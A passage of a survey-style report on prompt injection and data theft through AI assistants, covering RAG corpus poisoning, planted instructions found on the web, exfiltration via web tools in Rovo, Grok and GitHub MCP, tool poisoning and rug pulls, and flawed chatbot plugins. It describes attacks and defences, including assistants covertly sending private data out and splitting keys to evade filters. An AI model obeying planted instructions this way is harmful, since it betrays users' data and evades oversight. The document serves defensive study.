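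Keyword search is also the easier part of hybrid search to fool. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), words taken from the question accounted for most of the damage to BM25's rankings. Chang's strongest version of the attack already includes a copy of the question, so hybrid search might offer little protection against it, though nobody has reported testing this.

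Many systems also have a reranker, a slower second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks in an online shopping setting, using a complete system of search, reranker and answering model. Each attack altered a product's description to get that product recommended.

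In the full system, about a fifth of the altered product descriptions no longer ranked high enough in the search to reach the reranker. Attacks that added computed strings of tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the success rate of a fixed command to ignore all other instructions fell from over 40% to about 15%. Three attacks in which a language model wrote and revised the text still succeeded 40% to 54% of the time. One of these did slightly better in the full system than in the usual shortened test, because its text repeated the shopper's query, which raised its search ranking.

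The reranker in this system was itself a language model, so planted text could influence it too. When Yin and colleagues added it to a test with fixed search results, average attack success rose by 16.5 points. Cutting the list to the top five afterwards reduced attack success by only 4.6 points.

These results don't transfer directly to Chang's attack. Yin's computed strings failed here, but they were designed to sway the model that writes the answer, whereas Chang's are designed to win the search. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) is typical of several papers from that year. It found that existing attacks did much worse once the system had split documents into passages and reranked them, and then built an attack for the whole process that did much better. Reranking and hybrid search make attacks harder, and most companies would want them anyway because they improve ordinary results.

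### Defences at the retrieval step

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a filter can use it to reject gibberish. In the financial collection, Chang's planted texts averaged 154, against 47 for genuine ones, but a simple change to the planted text lowered its score to 14, and the attack still worked. A filter that also rejected unusually low scores might catch that version, but it would not catch fluent text. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, trained a model to write planted passages in natural language, and these scored 53–74, compared with 143 for the unaltered documents.

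A defender could make a planted document harder to retrieve by removing the attacker's tokens, but would need to know which ones they were. When Chang and colleagues hid ten tokens at random, retrieval stayed at 100%. Hiding exactly the right tokens reduced it noticeably, but many of them were common words such as "business", which are hard to identify as the attacker's.

RAGMask, one of Pathmanathan's two defences, fetches more passages than it needs, then tries to find the right tokens by hiding one short stretch of each passage at a time and recomputing the passage's similarity to the question. If the similarity drops sharply, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the passage again. The other defence, RAGPart, works on the documents in advance. It cuts each one into, say, five pieces, computes an embedding for each, and averages the embeddings in every combination of three, which gives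 ten versions of the document. It then searches with all ten versions and keeps the documents that come up most often.

The averaging is meant to dilute the planted tokens. If two of the five pieces contain them, nine of the ten three-piece combinations include at least one bad piece, but only three include both. If one bad piece in three is not enough to win the ranking, the attacker controls only three of the ten combinations and loses the vote.

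Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both defences made all the attacks they tried less successful, on four embedding models, with a small loss in ordinary search quality. However, those attacks added tokens to existing, irrelevant documents, whereas someone who writes a whole email can make every piece of it relevant. The researchers also acknowledge that neither defence can stop a false statement that is naturally close to the question.

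Other defences inspect passages after the search. The system in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) drops passages that appear to contain planted instructions. Ordinary clean-up of web pages already dealt with most hidden text. For instructions placed off-screen, it cut the attack's success rate from 32% to zero. It had almost no effect on instructions in plain view, which succeeded 43% of the time before clean-up and 42% after. Adding the gate at its strictest setting reduced this to 13%.

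Qian combined reranking and hybrid search with a method that has the model process each passage separately. Attackers' success rate in planting a false answer fell from 57.5% to 25.6%, but replies took six times as long. The strongest combination lowered the success rate to 21.3%. In a separate test, an attacker who tailored the document to the reranker regained 6.2 percentage points in retrieval rate.

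For web search, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks the retrieved pages for contradictions. When a malicious page ranked 25th, the system still selected it for 12.3% of questions, and for 12.6% when the attacker knew the defence. Knowing the defence made little difference here, but 25th place is a weak position for an attacker, and Chang's planted texts usually ranked first or second.

A defence's performance against an attacker who knows about it matters more than its first result. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which presents a three-layer defence, reports that the first layer failed against the mildest such attacker the team could devise. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on their seven attacks, and it recognised nearly all new examples of the same seven. Yet when one document in ten was malicious, about 29% of its alarms were false. A real company's files would contain a far smaller share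 of malicious documents, so at the same error rate nearly every alarm would be false.

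## Instructions hidden in web pages

Researchers wrote all the planted documents described so far, but other people have also planted instructions on the public web. In April 2026, two teams published the results of large searches for these instructions. They found thousands, but most were pranks, protests or attempts to keep AI companies' crawlers away, and very few were meant to steal anything. In experiments and product tests, however, a single page or file has often been enough to make an assistant send private data to a stranger.

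### Two scans of the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public web archive. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, because the same phrases appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The team reviewed the matches by hand, partly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

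The team found more with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. These extra cases don't help estimate how common such pages are, since the researchers retrieved only servers that matched their phrases. They do add to the picture of what people want from the models that read their pages:

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical demand |
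|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | Write a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or keys |

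Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job adverts, and 2% were in visitors' comments and posts. Some employers tell any AI that reads their advert to identify itself in the application, so that they can catch applicants who let an AI system apply for them. Some job candidates also use such instructions, and 48 of those in the data told a recruiter's screening system to favour a particular person.

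About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Over half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. Others were in comments in the page's code or in data meant for search engines. Most of the rest were in the page's text but hidden from human readers, for instance in tiny type or in the same colour as the background. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, it could see only 236 of the instructions on screen.

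In *AI threats in the wild*, Brunner, Liu and Pande described a similar search by Google. They also used Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. They first searched for common injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious text was part of the page's subject or looked out of place, and then checked the results by hand.

Google's team found a similar mixture. Many of the texts were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI readers change their tone. Some site owners asked AI summaries to include useful context, which the team considered harmless. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and one such text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. To deter AI readers, one site sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few texts tried to steal data or delete the reader's files,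 but these were crude, and the team thought most were individuals' experiments or pranks. The team saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google's team repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The team did not publish the underlying counts, which may well be small, since it describes the attempts at theft as few. A rise from 100 cases to 132 would be much weaker evidence of a trend than a rise from 10,000 to 13,200. In Khodayari's data, 66% of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained an instruction then. This shows that the instructions tend to stay up, but it does not measure growth, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed them by October 2025.

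It is also unclear whether anyone is organising these attacks. The security company Forcepoint did its own search and found identical wording on several sites, which its researchers say suggests "organized tooling", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari's team found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all cases, but no proof of coordination. People copying a popular joke or a standard notice from each other would produce the same pattern. One template appeared on 1,018 sites, on almost exactly one page each, and could have come from a single hosting company's default settings.

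### What the scans could not see

Both scans relied on known phrases, so they would miss instructions with unusual wording. They would probably have missed Aim's EchoLeak email, which read like a note to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Khodayari and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed instructions in other languages or inside images, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

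Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google's team had seen prompt injections on social media but planned to study them separately. A careful attacker can also show the planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and show a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The scans therefore under-represent attackers, including thieves, who try to avoid detection.

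Email is also outside both scans, and criminals have since used it to target AI assistants. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for these assistants, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The visible message was meant to fool the recipient, while the hidden instructions were meant to manipulate the recipient's assistant. Five days later Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, warned readers of the security company Malwarebytes' blog about emails of this kind. Nobody had reported a real theft by the EchoLeak method, so these emails are important evidence that criminals, and not only researchers, now write hidden instructions for assistants.

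### How often models obey what is already there

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted texts work by picking 100 different ones at random, each with the page it came from. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats and read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of writing the summary. The models followed the instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

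Models obeyed in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% with its HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and 0.2% with everything the server had sent. The researchers' explanation is that a model can tell from the code that a sentence is hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Small models, with up to eight billion parameters, did worst, obeying in 8% of plain-text trials.

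These numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. In 20% to 26% of the trials with HTML or the complete server response, the model failed to answer, usually because the page was too long for its context, so some of the apparent resistance was just this failure. The plain-text figure may also be too low, because converting a page to plain text normally discards headers, comments and metadata. If some of the sampled instructions were in those places, the models never saw them in that format.

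The two closed commercial models, one of them GPT-5.4, pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of trials and obeyed it in 0.6%. But in six trials across all models, the model warned about the instruction and then followed it, for example by switching to German.

A summary in German is harmless, but the trials measured only whether planted text could change an answer. The models had no private data and no tools for sending data out.

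### How a search tool can carry data out

The EchoLeak attack sent stolen data out when a browser loaded an image. An assistant that can search the web or open pages can send data out directly, because both actions transmit text to someone else's computer.

A tool that seems only to read the web can also send data to it. If an assistant searching for suppliers includes the name of an unannounced product in its query, the search provider learns the name, though an attacker elsewhere normally does not. Opening a page is more useful to an attacker because the request goes to the server specified in the address. If the attacker controls that server, they receive any private text in the address, as happened with the image in EchoLeak.

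Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested hidden instructions on 28 models. They built an agent with two tools, one to search a company's knowledge base and one to fetch web pages. The knowledge base held a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha". The user asked for a summary of a blog post, which contained part of a Wikipedia article and instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions told the agent to look up the secret, add it to a web address and open that address. An attempt counted as a success if the secret reached the researchers' server.

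The team used 89 versions of the instructions. It tried each one unaltered and in 11 disguised forms, including rewordings, a Hindi translation and several encodings, which made 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4, from xAI, leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, followed by Mercury, from Inception, at 29.1% and a large Qwen3 model at 28.3%. Fifteen of the 28 models leaked it in less than 2% of attempts, and six of those, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it.

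Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Rall and colleagues think training matters more, and observe that models from the same company tend to have similar rates. Their table only partly supports this, since xAI's three models ranged from 4.5% to 72.4%. Disguising the instructions made the attack less successful, because the model had to work out what they meant. The unaltered versions succeeded most often, in just over 12% of attempts across all models. Disguises might still help an attacker get past a separate filter, but the experiment didn't include one. Several of the most effective texts had been public since 2023, which suggests that some developers had not trained their models against even well-known attacks.

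The researchers gave the agent the address of the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get that page into the search results. But they tried each text only once per model, and a real attacker could keep trying.

### Leaks that the answer does not show

The user in Rall's experiment asked about the malicious page, but many assistants also automatically fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation, including its title and description, and add it to the context. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from the online marketplace eBay, examined what happens when the instructions are in that preview.

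Their agent ran on a small model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and had a secret key in its context. The user asked it to summarise a page. The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, description, main text or link text, and presented them as a routine technical check that the agent had to complete first. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages.

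In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was an ordinary summary with no trace of the theft. A company that checked only its assistant's answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks. Lan and colleagues argue for monitoring network traffic, and their control runs support this, because the agent contacted the attacker's server only during attacks.

Half of the attacks told the agent to divide the key into four pieces and send them separately. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent the key in one piece. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of runs, down from 97%, so a filter that inspects each request separately would have had much less to find. The exact figures for the split attack may be unreliable, because the paper reports a lower rate for the first three requests combined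 (16%) than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition of the measure.

Lan and colleagues then tested some defences, with 30 runs each. Labelling the web content as untrusted had no effect, and a stern warning in the developer's instructions reduced leaks only to 67%. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak, but this was almost certain because the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that was not on the list. Microsoft also had such a list, and the Copilot attacks bypassed it by using permitted services that forwarded requests.

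### Atlassian Rovo and the switch that left a tool behind

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can read both, as well as connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo that closely resembles Rall's experiment.

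In the demonstration, an employee finds a guide to organising tasks and uploads it to Rovo, unaware that it contains hidden instructions. The employee then asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should, but then adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address without asking for approval. If the employee returns to the conversation later, they see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the theft.

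The attack still worked when PromptArmor turned off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation. The setting disabled searching but left Rovo with a separate tool for opening search results. This tool would open any address, including one that Rovo had just put together from private data.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim first has to give Rovo the malicious file. PromptArmor had already argued that the source doesn't matter, and that a customer's support ticket or a connected service could also supply the instructions. That is plausible, and a support ticket would make the attack much more like EchoLeak, but the published demonstration used an uploaded file. The Hacker News also notes that nobody has independently reproduced the finding about the web search setting.

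PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July but heard nothing more, and it published its findings on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News found no sign of a fix by 8 August. Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans. Customers cannot patch it themselves, but administrators can limit which apps and groups of employees may use it.

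Atlassian had dealt faster with a different flaw. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) shows that a link could contain a question that Rovo would run when an employee clicked it, the same weakness Varonis had found in Copilot. The data left through Rovo's research agent, which can browse from site to site without supervision. Varonis told Rovo to gather internal data and take it to the public web as part of its "research". According to The Hacker News, the researcher who reported the flaw extracted a private key from Confluence, and Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward and fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July. Neither company says in its report whether that fix affected the attack through uploaded files, but PromptArmor's test almost a month later suggests that it did not.

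### Grok and the page with nothing to read

About two weeks after PromptArmor published its findings, the security company Adversa AI reported an unfixed flaw of the same kind in a consumer product, the web version of xAI's Grok. In the attack described in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (20 August 2026), the user asks Grok to summarise a web page, and Grok opens a second address with the user's data in it. The data consisted of the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything they had typed in the conversation, which in the demonstration included questions about their health. Grok showed no warning and asked for no confirmation.

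A scanner checking the page's text would have found no instructions, because the attacker had stored them in a form it could not read. They became readable only while Grok was processing the page, after a scan of incoming text would have finished. Adversa AI, which withheld the working text of the attack, argues that Grok also treated the instructions as more trustworthy because they seemed to come from Grok's own work rather than from a stranger's page. That would fit the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which planted text was much more successful when it imitated a model's own reasoning.

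Better scanning of pages might catch this particular disguise, but the last step of the attack was visible to xAI's software. Grok opened an address that was on an unfamiliar site and contained the user's conversation. Checking addresses before Grok opened them could have stopped the request, regardless of how the instructions had arrived.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not reply to further messages on 4 and 10 August. *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not answer The Register's questions either. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. Adversa AI sells a product that monitors AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results, but xAI has had ample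 opportunity to dispute this one.

### Why success rates differ so widely

Models followed hidden instructions 1.6% of the time in Khodayari's trials, while Lan's agent leaked in 99% of the runs that sent the key in one piece. Model size does not explain the difference, because Lan's model has seven billion parameters and Khodayari's models with up to eight billion parameters followed the instructions only 4.2% of the time.

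The instructions in the two studies were very different. Nearly all of those that Khodayari found tell the model to abandon its task, often for something pointless such as printing random numbers. Models have encountered many such demands, and Ye and colleagues found that recent ones mostly resist familiar wording. Lan's instructions presented the theft as a necessary part of the summary and asked for something the agent's tool was designed to do. Lan's conditions also favoured the attacker, as the paper acknowledges. The agent had little guidance from its developer, the key was already in its context, and the short page had little other text to compete with the instructions. Khodayari used real pages, where the instruction could be one line among thousands.

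Rall's average over all 28 models is 7.5%, which is closer to Khodayari's results than the figure for Grok 4 is. But an attacker can do better than the average by choosing a product with a weak model and using whichever text works best on it.

The reports on the Rovo and Grok cases give no success rates. PromptArmor and Adversa AI each tried to build a working attack and could revise it until it succeeded. Their reports show that a patient attacker could have stolen the data, but not how many attempts it would have taken.

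The scans allow a rough estimate for ordinary browsing. If one page in 124,000 contains an instruction and models obey 1.6% of the time, an assistant that summarised random pages would follow a planted instruction about once in eight million pages. The true rate could be higher, because the scans missed unfamiliar wording. It could also be lower, because assistants probably read popular sites more than obscure ones, and Khodayari found fewer instructions on the 10,000 most popular sites. Hardly any of the instructions it followed would have tried to steal anything.

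That estimate offers little reassurance to a company that an attacker has specifically targeted. The attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, test a page on it until the theft works, and only then send an employee the link.

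## Third-party plugins and connectors

The company that makes an assistant usually provides its web search too, whereas a plugin comes from someone else. For example, the travel company Kayak offered a plugin for ChatGPT in 2023 and wrote the text describing when the model should use it. When a user asked for a flight, Kayak's server received the route and dates, sometimes with extra details such as the user's country, and sent back a list of flights.

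Each of these steps creates a risk. The description can steer the model before the user has asked anything, the results can contain text that strangers wrote, and the plugin's maker receives whatever the model sends. Many plugins also need permission to act in the user's account on another service, and those permissions determine how much harm a misled model can do.

### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023. That June, *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined the 268 plugins in its store by reviewing their descriptions and technical specifications and testing the suspicious ones. It found 35 that could harvest users' data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and six that could take control of the conversation. These figures count plugins with those capabilities, which could have resulted from carelessness as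 easily as from malice.

One plugin for managing remote computers asked users for their password or private key. Another, PDF Exporter, turned conversations into PDF files and so received their full text, which included login details in the researchers' test, although the plugin's privacy policy said it collected no personal information. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. At least one plugin maker told the researchers that it had reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

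In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, showed that one plugin could set off another. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) describes his demonstration. A user asked ChatGPT to read a web page through a plugin called WebPilot. Instructions on the page made the model call a second plugin, Zapier, to fetch the user's latest email from Gmail. The model then put the result into a web address and had WebPilot open that address, which sent the email to the attacker. A journalist harmlessly reproduced the first half of the attack for Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. When asked to summarise an article, ChatGPT ended up searching for flights to Hawaii.

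Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* says the plugin version is worse in one respect, because the attacker can also obtain data that a plugin has only read. The plugins at greatest risk were those that acted as the user through OAuth, a standard way to give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. According to Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth. Rehberger sampled a few and found several that were vulnerable, including Chat with Code, which a malicious web page could direct to create projects in the user's GitHub account. OpenAI removed Chat with Code, but that did not fix the other vulnerable plugins.

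OpenAI later replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced MCP, in which the assistant's software (the client) requests a list of tools from each server. Some servers are packages that run on the user's computer with the user's access rights, while others run on the maker's machines. OpenAI reviewed the plugins in its store, but anyone can publish a server in the public MCP registry.

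### Private GitHub data in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes the best-known attack through an MCP server. The server was GitHub's own, and nobody had tampered with it.

The victim in the demonstration had a public repository (a project's collection of files) containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The victim had connected the GitHub server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, with access to all of them. The attack then took five steps:

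1. The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman project, as anyone with a GitHub account can, and put instructions in it.
2. The victim asked the assistant to look at the project's open issues.
3. The assistant fetched the issues, which brought the attacker's text into the model's context.
4. The model followed the instructions and used the same plugin to read the private repositories.
5. The model wrote what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, on the Pacman project. Pull requests on a public project are public, so the attacker only had to read it.

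The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the victim's plan to move to South America, and the victim's salary.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack at the fourth step. Invariant Labs notes that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. The model, Claude 4 Opus, was very new at the time, and its safety training did not prevent the theft. Invariant Labs gives no success rate, and it sells tools for monitoring agents, but its main argument does not depend on how often the attack works. GitHub could not fix the problem by repairing its server, because the server is supposed to read issues, read private files and open pull requests. Willison observed that this one plugin supplied all three conditions for data theft.

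### Four ways a plugin can fail

GitHub's server is a legitimate plugin that relayed text an attacker had planted. Three other failures start with the plugin itself: its description can contain instructions, it can change after the user approves it, or its maker can be dishonest from the start.

Plugins that can relay an attacker's text are hard to count because plugins are often meant to return text written by other people. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) ran automated tests on 414 MCP servers that were live on the internet in July 2026 and flagged 22 (5%) for prompt injection through tool results. The test sent instructions to a tool and checked, for instance, whether they came back in its output. A server like GitHub's can pass such a test and still carry an attack, because it returns text that strangers left there earlier. The share of servers that can relay planted text is therefore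 probably much higher than 5%.

The second failure is a description that contains instructions. In June 2023, Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin in OpenAI's store that could take over a ChatGPT session through its description alone. Invariant Labs demonstrated the same attack on MCP in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. The user may have no way to notice the attack. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows that a description can include characters that are invisible on the approval screen but still reach the model.

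Models are also worse at resisting poisoned descriptions than poisoned web pages. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five current models without any added defence. The models resisted at least 93% of attacks in three collections of planted web pages, files and other tool results, but 62% and 76% in two collections of attacks through MCP tools. The collections differ in other ways too, so the location of the text may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model has to rely on a tool's description to use the tool, which makes instructions there harder to dismiss.

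Two surveys from 2026 reached different results on how common poisoned descriptions are. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public registry and found none. Padilla flagged 47 of 414 live servers, or 11%, but used a broader category that also covers tools that change during a session and fake tools inserted through a request. Padilla also warns that the counts for each category come from heuristics whose accuracy nobody has yet measured. Kraishan's scanner looked only for recognisable wording and would miss disguised instructions. Crude poisoning of the kind seen in demonstrations is evidently rare in the registry, but neither survey shows how common carefully disguised poisoning is.

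The third failure, a change after approval, is known as a rug pull. The paper on invisible characters reproduced one in July 2026, on a test server built with a standard MCP toolkit. The server offered a tool that lists the files in a folder, and the user approved it. When the client requested the list of tools again in the same session, the server returned a different description for the tool, and nothing in the protocol signalled the change.

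In Kraishan's census, 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. In 41%, a description or destination had changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers (4%) had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool descriptions, so a change like the one in the July experiment would leave no trace there.

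The fourth kind of failure comes from a dishonest developer. In 2023 Iqbal and colleagues found two plugins in OpenAI's store with the same name and the same code but different developers. They could not establish whether the copy was malicious. In September 2025 the company Koi Security reported a clearer case, postmark-mcp, a package that let assistants send email. Its name suggested the email company Postmark, which was not involved. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not have helped, because the package itself leaked the emails.

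The 2026 surveys give no figure for dishonest makers because a code scan can't reveal a maker's intentions. Impersonation is easy, though. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists registries that accept a server without checking who is registering it. Earlier studies summarised in *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) found that users are poor at spotting impostor servers.

Ordinary security flaws are more common than any of these. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 7% of the scanned servers were open to the network without proper protection. Padilla reports that 92% of the live servers lacked OAuth and calls them unauthenticated, which is too strong because a server can use an access key instead. In the one scan where Padilla counted them, 106 of 464 servers had tools that needed no credentials.

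### Chatbot plugins on ordinary websites

Website owners also use "plugin" to mean software that adds a feature to a site. Many of these plugins now add a customer service chatbot. The plugin's developer, usually a small company, connects the site to a language model from a company such as OpenAI. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 web archive. By April 2025 they were on 17,474 sites, including some run by local governments, universities and airports.

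The first weakness lets a visitor forge the conversation history. A model needs the earlier messages in a chat to continue it. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, kept those messages in the visitor's browser, which sent them back with each new question. The plugins did not check whether the messages were genuine, so a visitor could add messages that the chatbot had never written. With seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could even add messages labelled as the developer's instructions.

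Kaya and colleagues tried to extract chatbots' hidden instructions on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the instructions worked 1% of the time, but a forged developer message worked 56% of the time. They then ran controlled tests on 11 models, trying to make a shop's chatbot write computer code. If the developer had told the chatbot to stick to its role, ordinary visitor messages never succeeded. Forged developer messages, which only OpenAI's models accepted, succeeded in 62% of attempts.

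Strict instructions helped much less when the attacker wanted the chatbot to misuse a tool, in this case by posting a malicious link to the company's internal chat. Attacks sent as ordinary visitor messages succeeded 38% of the time, about the same as with lax instructions. This matters more as website chatbots gain tools. Within about three months of the most popular plugin adding tools, 144 of its chatbots had at least one switched on.

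The second weakness is a form of indirect prompt injection. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the site's pages to help the chatbot answer questions about products, but they did not separate the shop's text from text written by customers, such as reviews. An attacker could post a review containing instructions, and the chatbot might retrieve it when another customer asked about the product.

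Kaya and colleagues estimated how many shops were already exposed by testing 100 e-commerce sites, picked at random from those using the most popular plugin. Planting anything on a real shop would have been unethical, so they asked each chatbot about complaints in existing reviews. Product pages on 36 of the sites showed customer reviews or comments, and the chatbots on 13 of those sites repeated details from them. The 13% figure comes from a small sample and a single plugin. It is probably too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The figure measures exposure, and the researchers did not report finding any malicious reviews.

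Many plugins made this problem worse by mislabelling the retrieved text. Seven of them passed it to the model as if the developer had written it. In the controlled tests, attacks using planted text succeeded 41% of the time when the software added the text to the developer's instructions, and 13% when it was labelled as a tool result. Ye and colleagues found that role labels offer only weak protection, and mislabelling the text removes that protection.

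Kaya and colleagues reported the forgery problem to eight plugin makers in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had solved it by moving the conversation history to its own servers. Another maker added a warning to its logs but left the weakness in place because some of its customers rely on editing messages. Neither had addressed the problem with reviews. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that finds the parts of a page written by customers, so that a plugin can leave them out. On 30 pages from 10 shops, it found the right sections, made one false identification, and cost about five cents per page.

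### Vetting, pinning and permissions

A company can vet a plugin before connecting it, but vetting has worked poorly so far. OpenAI's store approved plugins that asked for private keys, and Rehberger concluded that its review process was apparently not being enforced. Automated scanners produce many false alarms. When Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real. The number of GitHub stars a server's code had received was almost unrelated to the number of problems found. Servers with a history of unannounced changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, and a reviewer can check for such changes without reading any code.

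Vetting also goes out of date quickly. Among servers that changed, half did so on the day they were first published. A company can deal with this by pinning what it approved. For a package that runs on the user's computer, this means installing one exact version and reviewing any update before accepting it. Anyone who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp would not have received the one that copied emails. However, pinning also delays security fixes, since they have to wait for review too.

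A company cannot pin the code of a server that runs on the maker's machines. Kraishan recommends that clients at least record the server's host and warn the user if it changes. This would catch a move to another host but not new behaviour at the same address. *ProbeID* (2026) tries to detect new behaviour by making test calls when the company first accepts a tool, measuring how much the answers vary, and comparing later answers with the original ones. In an experiment with a simulated rug pull, this cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It did less well on seven real changes from the registry, refusing only three. For three of the four it let through, it had only one test call to compare. Such checks are also difficult because an honest tool's answers can change, as a weather service's should each day.

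Narrow permissions would have been the most direct defence against the GitHub attack. With an access token that covered only the Pacman project, the assistant could not have read the private repositories, whatever instructions the issue contained. Invariant Labs proposes a more flexible rule, under which an agent may use any repository but only one per session. It did not publish test results for the rule, but access control enforces it, so the protection does not depend on the model's judgement. However, the rule also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two projects.

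GitHub (2025) chose a less restrictive measure. In August 2025, it announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. This closes a common route for stolen credentials. Invariant Labs' demonstration leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad, which the scan would probably have missed because neither resembles a credential.

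Giving each plugin its own credential limits the damage if one leaks. The company can cancel that credential without disturbing anything else, and a thief cannot use it on other services. Kraishan estimates that about 0.5% of servers undermine this separation by passing a user's credential on to another service. The evidence for separate credentials is indirect, because none of these studies compared companies that use them with companies that do not. Separate credentials would not have helped in the GitHub case, where a single credential opened both the public and the private projects.

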